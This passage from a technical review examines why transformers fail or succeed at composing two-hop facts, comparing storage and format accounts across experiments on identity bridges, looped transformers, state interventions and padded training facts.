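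The timing of the scores is more meaningful than the difference between them, because the ID states, unlike the OOD states, help determine the central vector. An entity is the object of about 19 ID facts on average. Even if 19 states of equal length were at right angles to one another, each would have a cosine similarity of 1/√19, or about 0.23, with their average, while a new state at right angles to all of them would score zero.

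This gives a simple explanation of why the model succeeds on OI queries late in training. When the model learns II queries, its upper layers learn to retrieve Halden Press from the usual Oskar state and "employer". "Ines, mentor" initially produces a different Oskar state, but that state moves towards the cluster as training continues. Once it is close enough, the second lookup works without the upper layers having to learn anything new.

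In the larger model that Ye and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B, OOD alignment closely followed the fluctuations in accuracy on OI queries, which is less likely to be a coincidence than two curves that both rise. But ID cohesion did not closely track accuracy on II queries in this model. In the three-hop experiment, ID cohesion levelled off early, while accuracy on new chains of ID facts improved only gradually. A consistent representation of the bridge entity is therefore not enough, because the model must also learn the second lookup. Ye and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient.

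The reason the OOD states move is less certain. Ye and colleagues suggest that the many ID facts pull them into the existing clusters. In models with a smaller share of ID facts, alignment did stay low, and those models also failed on OI queries. But they were trained on fewer chains too, and no experiment has changed the alignment alone to see whether OI accuracy changes too.

Ye and colleagues call the success on OI queries "illusory" because it depends on ID facts that happen to shape the same states. That seems too harsh, since the model answers new combinations correctly by performing the second lookup on the entity that the first one found. The dependence on ID facts shows that this ability is fragile, but the model is still composing facts.

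### The identity bridge

If composition fails because a model represents the same entity differently as an answer and as a subject, training it to treat the two as the same should help. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added training examples in which the model receives a bridge entity, such as "Pavel", and has to output the same entity. They call this the identity bridge.

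Their standard training data contained isolated first-hop facts, isolated second-hop facts and identity examples, but no chains. Heads, bridge entities and answers came from three sets with no overlap. With N heads, N possible answers, C first relations and one second relation, there were C × N bridge entities, each belonging to one first relation. Lin and colleagues call C the complexity of the data, because each head leads to C different answers.

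Without identity examples, the models failed on two-hop queries. At C = 2, Lin and colleagues also took a GPT-2 model's state for a head and first relation and inserted it in place of the bridge entity in an isolated second-hop query. In the running example, the "Nora, mentor" state replaces "Pavel" in "Pavel, birthplace". The model had learned both facts but failed to produce the answer, so it could not use the result of the first lookup as the subject of the second.

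With identity examples, every model Lin and colleagues tested gained some ability to answer two-hop queries. At C = 1, three 12-layer transformers in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma answered almost perfectly. Their accuracy fell steadily as complexity increased to C = 9. When the researchers kept only some of the identity examples and hid or corrupted the rest, accuracy closely followed the proportion kept.

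These results seem to support the format account, but Lin and colleagues interpret them differently. They compared the transformers with a simpler model that has no successive layers in which to perform two lookups. Each input token contributes a fixed score to each possible output, and the model adds these scores. This model could also answer two-hop queries after training with identity examples, and its accuracy fell in parallel with a standard GPT-2's as complexity increased.

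A small calculation shows how this is possible. Gradient descent tends to give this model a score table with a low nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values), which favours tables whose rows share a common pattern. If each correct answer has to beat every other output by at least 1, solving Lin and colleagues' optimization problem for C = 1 and a very large number of entities gives approximately these scores:

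| Input token | Pavel | Turku | Other mentors | Other places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavel | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| mentor | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| birthplace | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The identity example consists of "Pavel" alone, so his own score has to exceed Turku's by 1 without any contribution from a relation. This is why his row has a 2 for Pavel and a 1 for Turku. To fit the training data, Nora's row needs only a 1 for Pavel. But if her score for Turku is 0, the entity-specific part of the table has a nuclear norm of about 2.83. If it is 0.5, her row is half of Pavel's and the norm falls to 2.5. Training therefore favours a link between Nora and Turku that no training example contains.

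For "Nora, mentor, birthplace", the scores add up to 1.25 for Turku, 0.75 for any other place and 0.25 for Pavel. The model gives the right answer without looking up Pavel.

Lin and colleagues prove two theorems about this simple model at C = 1. Both assume that training reaches the optimal solution, along with a technical condition that guarantees the solution has a symmetric form.

- With identity examples and enough entities, the correct answer receives the highest score on every two-hop query.
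- Without identity examples, the model answers every two-hop query incorrectly. The contributions of the two relations cancel out, and the remaining scores favour Pavel over Turku.

Lin and colleagues conclude that standard transformers also tend to solve this task by a shortcut that associates the head directly with the answer. The evidence is indirect, since two models can have similar accuracy for different reasons, but GPT-2's output scores at C = 1 also show a similar pattern.

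The format account has more support at higher complexity. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights restored much of the lost accuracy. In those models, the states for a head and first relation also moved closer to the states for the bridge entity, but they did not in the standard GPT-2. This suggests that a model can learn the same form for both, but that identity examples alone may not be enough.

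All of these datasets are far simpler than Wang and colleagues' graph, where each entity begins 20 × 20 = 400 chains. Those chains lead to about 360 different answers on average, compared with at most nine here. A direct association between Nora and one place helps little when she leads to hundreds of entities through different pairs of relations.

### Aligning the head with the bridge

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) clarifies the shortcut with a second proof, for a one-layer model with trainable attention. The paper studies analogical reasoning, in which a model transfers a property from one entity to another that resembles it. If the first-hop fact links Nora to the answer "Pavel" and the identity example links Pavel to the same answer, the model can learn similar internal features for Nora and Pavel. Whatever it then learns about Pavel also applies to Nora.

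Their theorems assume that the token vectors are random, of equal length and at right angles to one another. The vectors must also have many dimensions relative to the number of entities, and the initial weights and learning rate must be small. Training proceeds in two stages, first the attention layer and then the layer that produces the output. Under these conditions, the following holds with high probability:

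- If the data include identity examples, and the first-hop and identity examples occur sufficiently often relative to the second-hop facts, the model at some point fits its training data and answers every two-hop query correctly. The features of Nora and Pavel point in almost the same direction.
- If the data contain no identity examples, the model still fits its training data but performs at chance on two-hop queries throughout. The features of Nora and Pavel remain almost at right angles.

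A GPT-2 model trained in the ordinary way answered 99.7% of the two-hop queries correctly when its training data included identity examples, and none when it didn't. The average cosine similarity between the head and bridge entities was 0.96 with the identity examples and 0.02 without them.

The two-hop queries of Xu and colleagues leave out the first relation. The model receives "Nora, birthplace" and has to answer "Turku", the birthplace of the bridge entity, Pavel. This is possible only because each head has a single first-hop fact and no birthplace of its own. In a graph where Nora has a mentor, a neighbour and a birthplace, a model that treated her like Pavel would get her own birthplace wrong, and it could not also treat her like her neighbour Oskar. The theorems explain how entities can come to share features, but not how a model uses a relation to select a bridge entity.

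The additive model has the same limitation. By the scores in the table above, "Nora, birthplace" also leads to Turku.

Resemblance helps explain a result from pretrained models. Xu and colleagues prove that a model transfers a property from one entity to another if it learns what the two have in common before it learns the property, but not if it learns them in the reverse order. GPT-2 succeeded in 100% of cases with the first order and 0.7% with the second. Feng and colleagues had found the same kind of asymmetry when they taught a model people's cities and animals in different orders.

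Lin and colleagues also looked for direct associations in pretrained models. After fine-tuning models on single facts, they gave them prompts that omitted the first relation, such as one asking for the city where a novel, rather than its author, was born. The probability of the author's birthplace increased, but only slightly for two-hop questions that the models still got wrong. This fits the shortcut interpretation, but a model could also treat the prompt as a question about the author and perform both lookups.

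### Back-patching

The earliest evidence that a bridge entity can be present but unusable came from experiments on pretrained models that copied a later layer's state into an earlier layer, a method called back-patching. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues found that for up to 66% of the queries a model had answered incorrectly, at least one back-patch produced the correct answer.

Both accounts can explain this result. On the storage account, the back-patch works because it brings the bridge entity to layers that contain the second fact. On the format account, it works because the earlier layers can read the bridge entity in the form the later layer gives it, but the layers that would normally perform the second hop cannot. In a pretrained model, researchers cannot tell which of these problems the back-patch fixed.

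A clearer test would be to take a grokked transformer and, in the IO query "Nora, neighbour, birthplace", move the Oskar state from layer 5 back to the first layers, which do store his birthplace. This would probably fail without further training. In the standard model of Zhang and colleagues, the layer 5 state for a bridge entity had a cosine similarity of about zero with the layer 1 state for the same entity as a subject, though sharing weights between layers raised it considerably. The two accounts may therefore describe parts of the same problem, since the lower layers that store the fact probably cannot read the state, and the upper layers that can read it appear to lack the fact.

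### One bridge state, two outcomes

The format account explains the delay on OI queries well but has difficulty with the permanent failure on IO queries. The same Oskar state leads to Halden Press in "Nora, neighbour, employer" but not to Leeds in "Nora, neighbour, birthplace", so the state's form cannot be generally unreadable. The form of "birthplace" cannot be the problem either, since the model uses that relation with many other bridge entities. The storage account predicts this fact-by-fact pattern.

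The format account could be refined to allow for it. The Oskar state might contain separate information for each relation and lack only the part used to look up "birthplace". Some evidence suggests that these states reflect more than an entity's identity. Zhang and colleagues found that two entities had more similar layer 5 states when more of their facts had the same objects, or when more of the facts leading to them had the same subjects or relations. But if the Oskar state supports a lookup of Halden Press but not of Leeds, the model is still missing information specific to one fact, though from the lower layers instead of the upper ones.

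Zhang and colleagues repaired the failure by training layers 6 to 8 on existing layer 5 states, which also counts against this refinement. The existing Oskar state was enough to find Leeds once the upper layers were trained on that lookup.

Both obstacles affect an OO query such as "Ines, mentor, birthplace". Early in training, "Ines, mentor" produces an Oskar state that the upper layers cannot use for any second lookup. Later, that state joins the other Oskar states and leads to Halden Press when the next relation is "employer", but it still does not lead to Leeds when the next relation is "birthplace".

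## Tests with weights shared between lower and upper layers

According to the storage account, composition fails because each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the second hop can't use facts stored in the lower layers. Researchers can test this by making layers 5 to 8 use the same weights as layers 1 to 4. Training on "Oskar, birthplace" then changes the same weights that the model must use to find Leeds in "Nora, neighbour, birthplace". If the account is right, a fact learned once should be available to both hops, and OOD composition should appear.

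An eight-layer model whose lower and upper halves share weights is equivalent to a four-layer block that runs twice, with the output of the first pass as the input to the second. Researchers call this a looped or recurrent-depth transformer.

The prediction assumes the model can retrieve a fact in one pass. An isolated query also goes through the block twice, so the model could start looking up Oskar's birthplace in the first pass and finish in the second. In a chain, the first pass has to find Oskar, which leaves only the second pass for his birthplace.

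The layer-storage explanation also predicts that a looped model will begin to answer IO queries at about the same time as II queries. A looped model that answers II queries already performs second hops with the weights that store every fact, so it doesn't need to learn a second copy of the facts.

### Composition appears, but late

Wang and colleagues ran the first test on their graph of 2,000 entities, at φ = 12.6. OOD accuracy had stayed at zero in all their standard models. With shared weights it rose, but much more slowly than ID accuracy. They plot the curve but don't report a final value.

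The rise supports the storage account. The delay is harder to explain if one stored copy serves both hops. But the OOD queries combine two OOD facts, so the delay could come from the first lookup, which is slow for OOD facts in standard models too.

Zhang and colleagues used the same layer arrangement and tested all four types of query. They trained looped versions of two architectures on artificial facts and on natural-language questions from Wikidata5M, a collection of real facts.

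| Looped model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, artificial facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama style, artificial facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 style, Wikidata5M | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama style, Wikidata5M | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The IO column is the most informative because it isolates the second hop. Standard training left IO accuracy at almost zero after 3.5 million steps. Looped training took about 1.2 million steps to raise it.

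From Wikidata5M, Zhang and colleagues selected 100 well-connected people and everything directly linked to them, which gave 15,375 ID facts, 809 OOD facts and 110,700 training chains. They limited each answer to at most a fifth of the chains with the same two relations, so guessing from the relations can't explain an IO accuracy of 74% or more. But the comparison includes no standard model trained on these data, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from sharing weights.

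An appendix to the same paper gives lower figures for the shared-weight model, 80% on OI queries and 60% on OO queries. The paper does not explain the difference, but the higher figures may come from a deeper model. The paper also reports that looped models with more layers generalize better, and that a four-layer one reached only about 10% on OO queries. Even 60% is far above the standard model's near-zero accuracy on OO queries.

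OO accuracy in the table is also lower than it would be if the two hops succeeded independently, which the storage account does not predict. With independent hops, OO accuracy should be roughly the product of OI and IO accuracy. That product is 94% for the GPT-2 model on artificial facts and 82% for the Llama model, but the measured accuracies are 84% and 54%. Both Wikidata5M results also fall short, each by 11 percentage points.

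An OOD first fact therefore impairs composition more when the second fact is OOD too. This could happen if "Ines, mentor" produces a slightly unusual state for Oskar. The model might still retrieve the second fact from that state if it was trained on that fact as the second hop in chains, but it might require a more typical state if it learned the fact only from isolated queries.

### Three changes at once

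Sharing weights makes each fact available to both hops, but it also affects how the bridge entity is represented. The same weights process both embeddings and hidden states, which pushes the two towards a common format. The format account would therefore also predict success.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a state in a two-hop query, such as the one for Oskar at "neighbour", with the corresponding state in the isolated query "Oskar, birthplace". They also compared the layer 4 states with the embeddings of the same entity or relation.

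| States compared | Cosine similarity, standard | Cosine similarity, looped |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity at layer 5, same entity as subject at layer 1 | −0.003 | 0.81 |
| Second relation at layer 5, same relation at layer 1 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Bridge entity at layer 4, its embedding | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Second relation at layer 4, its embedding | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The first row changes most. Part of its similarity may come from the design, because layers 1 and 5 of the looped model share weights and so tend to produce similar outputs from similar inputs. The last row moves in the opposite direction, so sharing weights does not pull every state towards its embedding.

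Zhang and colleagues explain the looped model's success by this alignment. But their standard model answers II queries perfectly with a similarity of about zero in the first row, because its upper layers have learned to read bridge entities in a form that does not resemble an input. The resemblance is needed only when the second hop relies on weights that learned the fact from inputs. The looped model gains both alignment and access to the stored fact, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone which of them the standard model lacked.

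Sharing also halves the number of independent layer weights, from roughly 57 million to 28 million in a model of this width. With fewer weights, the model has less capacity to memorize chains, which might make it more likely to learn a general solution.

The storage argument predicts that a looped model should favor composition over memorization more strongly than a standard model does. At φ = 12.6, memorizing everything means storing 518,800 items. That is about 6.7 times as many as composition requires in a standard model and 13 times as many as it requires in a looped model, which stores each of the 40,000 facts only once.

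Zhang and colleagues also achieved high IO accuracy without sharing weights when they trained the upper layers on embeddings, so success does not require fewer weights. But that training gave the upper layers the facts and the input format together, so it is only a partial control.

### Controls for size and depth

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* helps to separate the effect of weight sharing from that of model size. It tests a block of four layers run once, twice, four or eight times, so all four versions have the same number of layer weights. The experiments used as much training data as the headline run of 2024.

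The four-layer block failed completely on OOD queries when it ran only once, which makes it an ordinary four-layer transformer. An ordinary eight-layer transformer also failed completely, although it does as much computation as the block does in two runs. When the block ran twice, it learned to answer OOD queries, and its accuracy converged after about 7,000 epochs.

In another experiment from the same paper, on a smaller graph, ordinary four-layer models learned chains of two or three ID facts. This suggests that the four-layer failure was not due to having too few layers for two lookups. Without sharing, then, neither a small set of weights nor eight layers of computation seems sufficient. An exact control would combine the two without sharing, for example in an eight-layer model with narrower layers.

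The version with four passes first fitted its training data, then learned to answer ID test queries, and began to answer OOD queries only once its ID accuracy was almost perfect. Wang and colleagues saw the same order.

With four passes through the block, OOD accuracy also converged after about 2,000 epochs, sooner than with two. Two passes already give both hops access to every stored fact, so the storage account does not explain the gain. Extra passes might help by leaving time for a first lookup that finishes late, or by gradually converting the bridge entity into a form the block can read.

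A causal analysis in the paper supports the first of these explanations. The researchers corrupted the head entity and first relation, restored the original state at the first relation at one depth, and measured how much the correct answer recovered. In the standard eight-layer model, the logit lens showed that the bridge entity became readable at about layer 5 for ID queries, but only from layer 7 for OOD queries, which is too late for a second hop. In the looped model, the state at the first relation affected the answer at every layer of the first pass.

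This conflicts with the finding by Wang and colleagues that the bridge entity appears at layer 5 in OOD queries too. It also fits poorly with the high OI accuracy that Zhang and colleagues obtained from a standard model, unless retrieval moves to lower layers during very long training.

If this standard model retrieved facts late, sharing weights may have fixed its first hop as well as its second. The OOD queries in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* all combine two OOD facts, so we cannot tell from them how much each fix contributed. The IO results of Zhang and colleagues do not have this problem.

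### Changing only the form of the bridge entity

The clearest way to distinguish the storage and format accounts is to keep the weights fixed and change only the state passed between the hops. *DiscoLoop* reports such an experiment on a two-pass looped transformer.

The data came from two graphs with no shared entities, the design that Zhang and Chen later adopted. The model trained on 10,000 isolated facts, half from each graph, and on 10,000 chains from the first graph. The OOD test used chains from the second graph.

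After 3,000 epochs, the model answered every training example correctly, but only 71.1% of the ID test queries and 8.3% of the OOD test queries. The researchers then read its predictions after the first pass through the shared layers to find out where it went wrong.

- The model answered all isolated queries correctly after one pass. It could therefore retrieve every fact with a single use of the block, as the prediction about sharing requires.
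- It answered only 8.8% of its training chains correctly after one pass, against 100% after two. It had not simply memorized the answers in the first pass.
- In the test chains, it assigned a probability of almost 1 to the correct bridge entity after the first pass, for both ID and OOD queries.

The first lookup had succeeded, and the shared weights contained the second fact. But the average cosine similarity between the state for the bridge entity and that entity's embedding was only 0.33 in ID queries and 0.27 in OOD queries.

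Between the two passes, the researchers moved this state towards the embedding of whichever entity the model itself considered most likely:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × normalized embedding of the most likely entity

The model received no further training and was not given the correct bridge entity. With α = 0.1, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, both ID and OOD accuracy came close to 100%.

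The intervention did not change the weights, so the model's earlier failure cannot have been due to a missing fact. At higher values of α, the second pass receives something close to the ordinary query "Oskar, birthplace", which the model can already answer. Before the intervention, the model had trouble using Oskar when he was the result of another lookup.

The similarity scores, 0.33 and 0.27, are too close to fully explain the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. The gap probably also arises because training chains teach the block to look up ID facts from these imperfect bridge states, while it learns OOD facts only from embeddings. An OOD lookup therefore depends more on how closely the bridge state resembles an embedding.

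The researchers also built the correction into the architecture. Between passes, their modified model adds an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probability it assigns each token. It reached near-perfect accuracy on both test sets. An ordinary transformer with as much computation and twice as many layer weights stayed below 20% on ID queries and near zero on OOD queries.

The modified model also did better than the plain looped model when the researchers phrased the facts and questions in English. It answered about 95% of OOD queries correctly, while the plain looped model answered about 90% of ID queries correctly but failed on OOD ones. On artificial three-hop chains, the modified model answered about 65% of OOD queries correctly and the plain looped model almost none.

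These comparisons are less direct than the intervention because the extra signal also changed how the model learned. The modified model stopped memorizing chains within a single pass much earlier than the plain looped model did. Part of its advantage could therefore come from better training rather than from a more readable bridge entity at test time.

### When sharing is not enough

The plain looped model's OOD accuracy of 8.3% is far below the 84% that Zhang and colleagues report. The two experiments differ in the number of training chains per ID fact (2 in one and 7.2 in the other) and in their OOD facts. Entities from the second graph never serve as bridges in training, whereas nearly every entity does in Zhang and colleagues' random split.

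Zhang and Chen also found no OOD generalization in a looped model trained on two or four two-hop sentences per fact. They point out that earlier successful experiments used far more, 12.6 in the experiment of Wang and colleagues and about 6.8 in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. Because Zhang and Chen also used separate graphs, their result does not show whether the small number of two-hop sentences or the unfamiliar bridge entities caused the failure. Training a looped model on the random split with only two two-hop sentences per fact would distinguish between these two causes.

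The storage account alone implies that neither difference should matter much once a looped model has learned to compose ID facts, because the model stores OOD facts in the same weights. The format account implies that both matter, because training on chains forces the model to produce bridge entities that a further lookup can use. A model trained on few chains, or on none with a particular entity, has been under less training pressure to do so.

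### Facts learned after grokking

A looped model that has learned to apply one store of facts twice should be able to compose a new fact as soon as it learns it. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* tested this with a weight-sharing transformer trained on the usual graph at φ = 18.

In the original training, the model learned to find the bridge entity before it could reliably use it. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps and began to recover the correct bridge entity in OOD queries over the next 200,000. But its ability to turn that entity into the right answer stabilized only after about a million steps. For much of that time, the second hop was unreliable even though the bridge entity was readable and the second fact was in the shared weights.

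The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 new facts, each giving an existing entity a relation it had not had before. To prevent forgetting, they included 8,000 of the old ID facts and the chains those facts form with one another. No chain in the fine-tuning data contained a new fact.

The model could use a new fact as a first hop almost immediately. When the new fact was the second hop, it still recovered the correct bridge entity but failed to give the answer. Suppose it learned in fine-tuning that Pavel's dentist is Oskar and his landlord is Ines. It could then answer "Pavel, dentist, employer", which ends with an old fact, but not "Nora, mentor, landlord", although it had learned that Nora's mentor is Pavel.

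Sharing weights therefore does not guarantee that a fact learned in isolation will work as both the first and second hop. Late retrieval is an unlikely cause, because the model retrieved new facts early enough to use them as first hops. The format account explains the failure better. The model learned about Pavel's landlord from Pavel's embedding, and the state it produces for Nora's mentor may not be close enough to that embedding to retrieve the new fact.

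The failure may not be permanent, since the paper reports that a second phase of grokking, or substantially more data about the new facts and their combinations, can establish the missing hop. The fine-tuning chains were also sparse. By a rough count, the 8,000 old facts form about 32,000 chains, or four per fact, compared with 18 per fact in the original training.

Other runs in the paper show that high OOD accuracy in a looped model does not prove that it looks up one fact and then the other. In one run, the researchers added training chains that used OOD facts as second hops but never as first hops. The model learned to answer the OOD test queries, yet the correct bridge entity did not appear in its middle layers. When fine-tuned on new facts, the model memorized them but could not combine them with old ones, even when the new fact was the first hop.

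The intervention from *DiscoLoop* could show why new facts fail as second hops. Researchers could move the fine-tuned model's state for Nora's mentor towards Pavel's embedding between lookups. If the model then named Pavel's landlord, the second hop could already use the fact, and the original failure would have come from how the model represented the bridge entity. If it still failed, fine-tuning must have stored the fact in a way that only an isolated query can use, even though both hops run on the same weights.

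## Whether a change in the training data is enough

Looped models can use some facts as second hops after seeing them only in isolation. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of standard transformers to their "non-recurrent design", which prevents layers from sharing what they store, and conclude that better composition needs some way for layers to share it. Venuto and Venuto argue instead that the failure is "not a fundamental architecture limitation". They kept the standard architecture, changed only how the training data present single facts, and report that the model then composed OOD facts.

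### Showing each fact in the second-hop position

In the original data, a relation appears at a different position in an isolated fact than in the second half of a chain. "Oskar, birthplace" has two tokens, and the model predicts Leeds at the second. In a chain, the model forms the bridge entity at the second token, and the second relation is the third token. A GPT-2-style model adds a learned vector for each position to the input, so "birthplace" enters the network as a different vector in the two cases.

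Venuto and Venuto removed this difference by putting a filler token in front of the fact.

| Example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated fact | Oskar | birthplace | | Leeds |
| Padded fact | filler | Oskar | birthplace | Leeds |
| OO query, test only | Ines | mentor | birthplace | Leeds |

In the padded fact, Oskar's name is in the position where the bridge entity would form in a chain, and "birthplace" is in the position of the second relation. The filler carries no information, and the model never has to predict it.

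The experiment had four steps:

1. Venuto and Venuto generated facts and ID training chains in the same way as Wang and colleagues, on a graph of 200 entities and 20 relations.
2. They kept every isolated fact in its usual two-token form.
3. They added a padded version of every fact, both ID and OOD.
4. They trained an eight-layer model of the original width from scratch and tested it on chains of two OOD facts.

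The graph has 200 × 20 = 4,000 facts, of which 3,800 are ID and 200 are OOD. At φ = 12.6, there are 47,880 training chains, so adding one padded version of each fact makes the training set only about 8% larger. No training chain contains an OOD fact.

Without the padded facts, OOD accuracy stayed near zero. With them, it rose late in training, as in grokking, and eventually reached 100%.

This success requires both lookups to work with OOD facts. After the embedding training that Zhang and colleagues tried, OOD facts mostly failed as first hops. Padding apparently avoids this problem.

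### Removing parts of the new training data

Venuto and Venuto repeated the experiment with one part of the training data missing or reduced each time.

| Change to the full training set | ID queries | OO queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | succeed | succeed |
| No padded ID facts | succeed | fail |
| Only some OOD facts padded | succeed | partly succeed |
| No two-hop examples | fail | fail |

The failure without padded ID facts is the most surprising of these results, because the model still saw every OOD fact in the second-hop position and still learned to compose ID facts. It apparently treated the padded OOD facts as a separate task from composition. Venuto and Venuto suggest that padded ID facts link the two tasks, because the model also knows those facts from training chains.

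The last row shows that the model does not learn composition from padded facts alone. It has to learn composition from chains of ID facts, and padding then lets it compose OOD facts too.

Partial padding could show what the model learns. If padding stores particular facts in the upper layers, the model should succeed on OO queries whose second fact had a padded version and fail on the others. If padding teaches a general way of using isolated facts, the model should improve on both groups. Venuto and Venuto report only one accuracy curve for all OO queries, so distinguishing the two possibilities would require splitting the same test results by whether the second fact had a padded version.

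None of the ablations tests whether the position of the entity matters. A control could put the filler in the middle, as in "Oskar, filler, birthplace". Every fact would still appear in a second, three-token format, but Oskar would no longer be at the position where the bridge entity forms. If OO accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would not depend on aligning the entity with that position.

### The identity-bridge control

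Venuto and Venuto also tried a version of Lin and colleagues' identity bridge on their own graph, again without two-hop examples. The model fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on both ID and OOD chains stayed at zero.

Venuto and Venuto's graph has 20 relations that can occur at either hop. This makes the task much harder than the original, where accuracy had already declined with nine first relations. They describe their test as a conceptual adaptation, not an exact reproduction.

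The control shows that identity examples cannot replace two-hop examples on this graph. Padding also failed without two-hop examples, so the control cannot establish that padding works better than identity examples. A fair comparison would add identity examples to the ordinary training data, which includes the ID chains. The storage account predicts that the model would still fail on OO queries, since repeating "Oskar" gives the upper layers no information about his birthplace.

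### What the storage account predicts

The storage account does not clearly predict that padding would help. On that account, the upper layers lack Oskar's birthplace because no training example requires them to supply it. But a padded fact still names Oskar and "birthplace" directly, so the lower layers could retrieve it just as they retrieve the isolated fact. Training would then still not require the upper layers to store it.

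The number of stored facts doesn't favour the upper layers either. If the lower layers answer the padded facts, the model needs 4,000 facts there and about 3,800 copies in the upper layers for its training chains, or about 7,800 in total. Storing the OOD facts in the upper layers as well would bring the total to 8,000. Other factors could outweigh this small difference, but it favours leaving the OOD facts out of the upper layers.

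The account can still accommodate the result if the lower layers do not in fact answer the padded facts. One way this could happen is as follows:

1. Training chains teach the upper layers to look up ID facts from an entity at position 2 and a relation at position 3.
2. A padded ID fact, such as "filler, Pavel, birthplace", has the same layout. The model can answer it with the existing upper copy if the lower layers turn the token "Pavel" into the kind of state that represents him as a bridge entity.
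3. The model learns to do this for entities in general, so "filler, Oskar, birthplace" also reaches the upper layers as a lookup.
4. The upper layers have no answer for this lookup yet, so the prediction error trains them to store Leeds.
5. In "Ines, mentor, birthplace", the lower layers find Oskar, and the upper layers can now use the new copy.

This sequence would explain the ablations. Without training chains, the upper layers never learn the lookup in the first step. Without padded ID facts, nothing leads the model to use that lookup for the padded OOD facts, and the lower layers can retrieve them. If only some OOD facts are padded, the upper layers gain copies of only those.

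Zhang and colleagues' embedding experiments make the final step plausible, because facts that the upper layers learned from token embeddings also worked in chains. But those experiments forced the upper layers to do the lookup, whereas a padded fact passes through the whole network, so its lookup need not happen there.

Venuto and Venuto suggest a similar but more general explanation, that the shared format encourages the model to process ID and OOD facts with the same second-hop computation. They did not examine the model's hidden states or attention, so both their explanation and the more specific one above are conjectures.

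### A masking test on padded facts

The attention-blocking method of Zhang and colleagues could show where the model answers padded facts. Researchers would give the trained model "filler, Oskar, birthplace" and block "birthplace" from attending to "Oskar" in three neighbouring layers at a time. The two possibilities predict opposite results if the second hop again happens in layers 6 to 8.

| Blocked layers | If the lower layers do the lookup | If the upper layers do the lookup |
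|---|---|---|
| Lower layers | accuracy drops markedly | accuracy hardly changes |
| Layers 6 to 8 | accuracy hardly changes | accuracy drops almost to zero |

Zhang and colleagues found the first pattern for ordinary isolated facts and the second for chains. The proposed explanation predicts the second pattern for padded facts, both ID and OOD. For the model trained without padded ID facts, it predicts the first pattern for padded OOD facts, because they would never have become part of the upper-layer lookup.

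The test should have separate results for ID and OOD facts, and repeating it during training would also help. If the explanation is right, padded OOD facts should start to depend on attention in the upper layers before or when OO accuracy rises.

Even if blocking the lower layers reduced accuracy, those layers might only be passing on Oskar's identity. The linear-map test of Zhang and colleagues would check this by showing whether the answer is already present by layer 5. If it is, the lower layers have done the lookup.

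That result would be a serious problem for the proposed explanation, because the model would be composing OOD facts even though training on the padded examples gave no pressure to store them in the upper layers. Researchers would then have to block attention from "birthplace" to "mentor" on the OO queries themselves. If blocking it in layers 6 to 8 no longer changed the model's answers, padding might have moved the second hop to earlier layers. If it still changed them, the upper layers would have acquired the facts in a way the incentive argument does not cover.

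### How far the result reaches

The result comes from one preprint, whose text does not give the number of random seeds. The main test set is also small, with only about 200 OO chains, because the graph has 200 OOD facts, each followed by 20 facts of which 5% are OOD. This is enough to distinguish complete success from complete failure, but less than ideal for measuring the partial success in the second ablation, where each query counts for half a percentage point.

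The test also leaves out about 37% of the OOD facts, by the Poisson approximation, because each is the second hop of only one OO chain on average. Full accuracy on OO queries therefore shows only that roughly 125 of the 200 facts work as second hops. IO queries would test nearly all 200, because about 19 ID facts lead to each entity. In the ablations, IO queries would also show which hop fails, which the OO score cannot do.

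Weight decay was 0.03, compared with 0.1 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Weaker weight decay can't explain the success by itself, since the model without padded facts used the same setting and failed. But weight decay discourages storage that the training data don't require, which may include the copies of the OOD facts in the upper layers. Padding might therefore work less well at 0.1, or it might work better, because stronger weight decay also makes grokking faster.

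Venuto and Venuto repeated the main experiment on a graph of the original size. OOD accuracy rose again but had not reached 100% when training ended. They expect it would have with more training, and they attribute the delay to the graph's lower density, since each entity has only 20 of the 200 relations.

A simpler explanation is the amount of training. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the larger graph has ten times as many facts and, at the same φ, ten times as many chains. The model for the larger graph trained on each example about a tenth as often. Wang and colleagues found that the lag before ID generalization stays about the same when measured in passes through the data, so a larger graph should need more steps. A longer run would show whether OO accuracy reaches 100%.

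The ablations on the larger graph are harder to interpret for the same reason. Without padded ID facts, OO queries failed, as on the small graph. They also failed completely when only some of the OOD facts had padded versions. If padding simply gives the upper layers a copy of each fact, the facts with padded versions should still have worked. Venuto and Venuto acknowledge that success may only have been delayed.

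### Other changes to the training data

Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of supplementing their biographies, and none enabled GPT-2 to compose facts about held-out people. The additional text covered only people in the exposed group, so this result need not contradict that of Venuto and Venuto. In the terms of the padding experiment, only the ID facts had a second format.

Like padded facts, some of the new text named the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". This format didn't reliably help, even for exposed people, whose facts the model had seen in chains. On its own, it left their two-hop accuracy at 2%, presumably because the model could read the friend's name instead of retrieving it. Adding it to sentences that omitted the name raised their accuracy from 54% to 68% in GPT-2, but in a Llama-style model their accuracy fell from 69% to 58%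 with the same addition.

The biography results also cast doubt on position as a general explanation. Karmim and colleagues wrote five versions of each biography, with the attributes in different orders, for both held-out and exposed people. Their models used rotary position embeddings, which represent the distances between tokens instead of assigning a fixed vector to each position. Facts about held-out people thus appeared in more than one position, unlike in the synthetic data, but the models still could not compose them.

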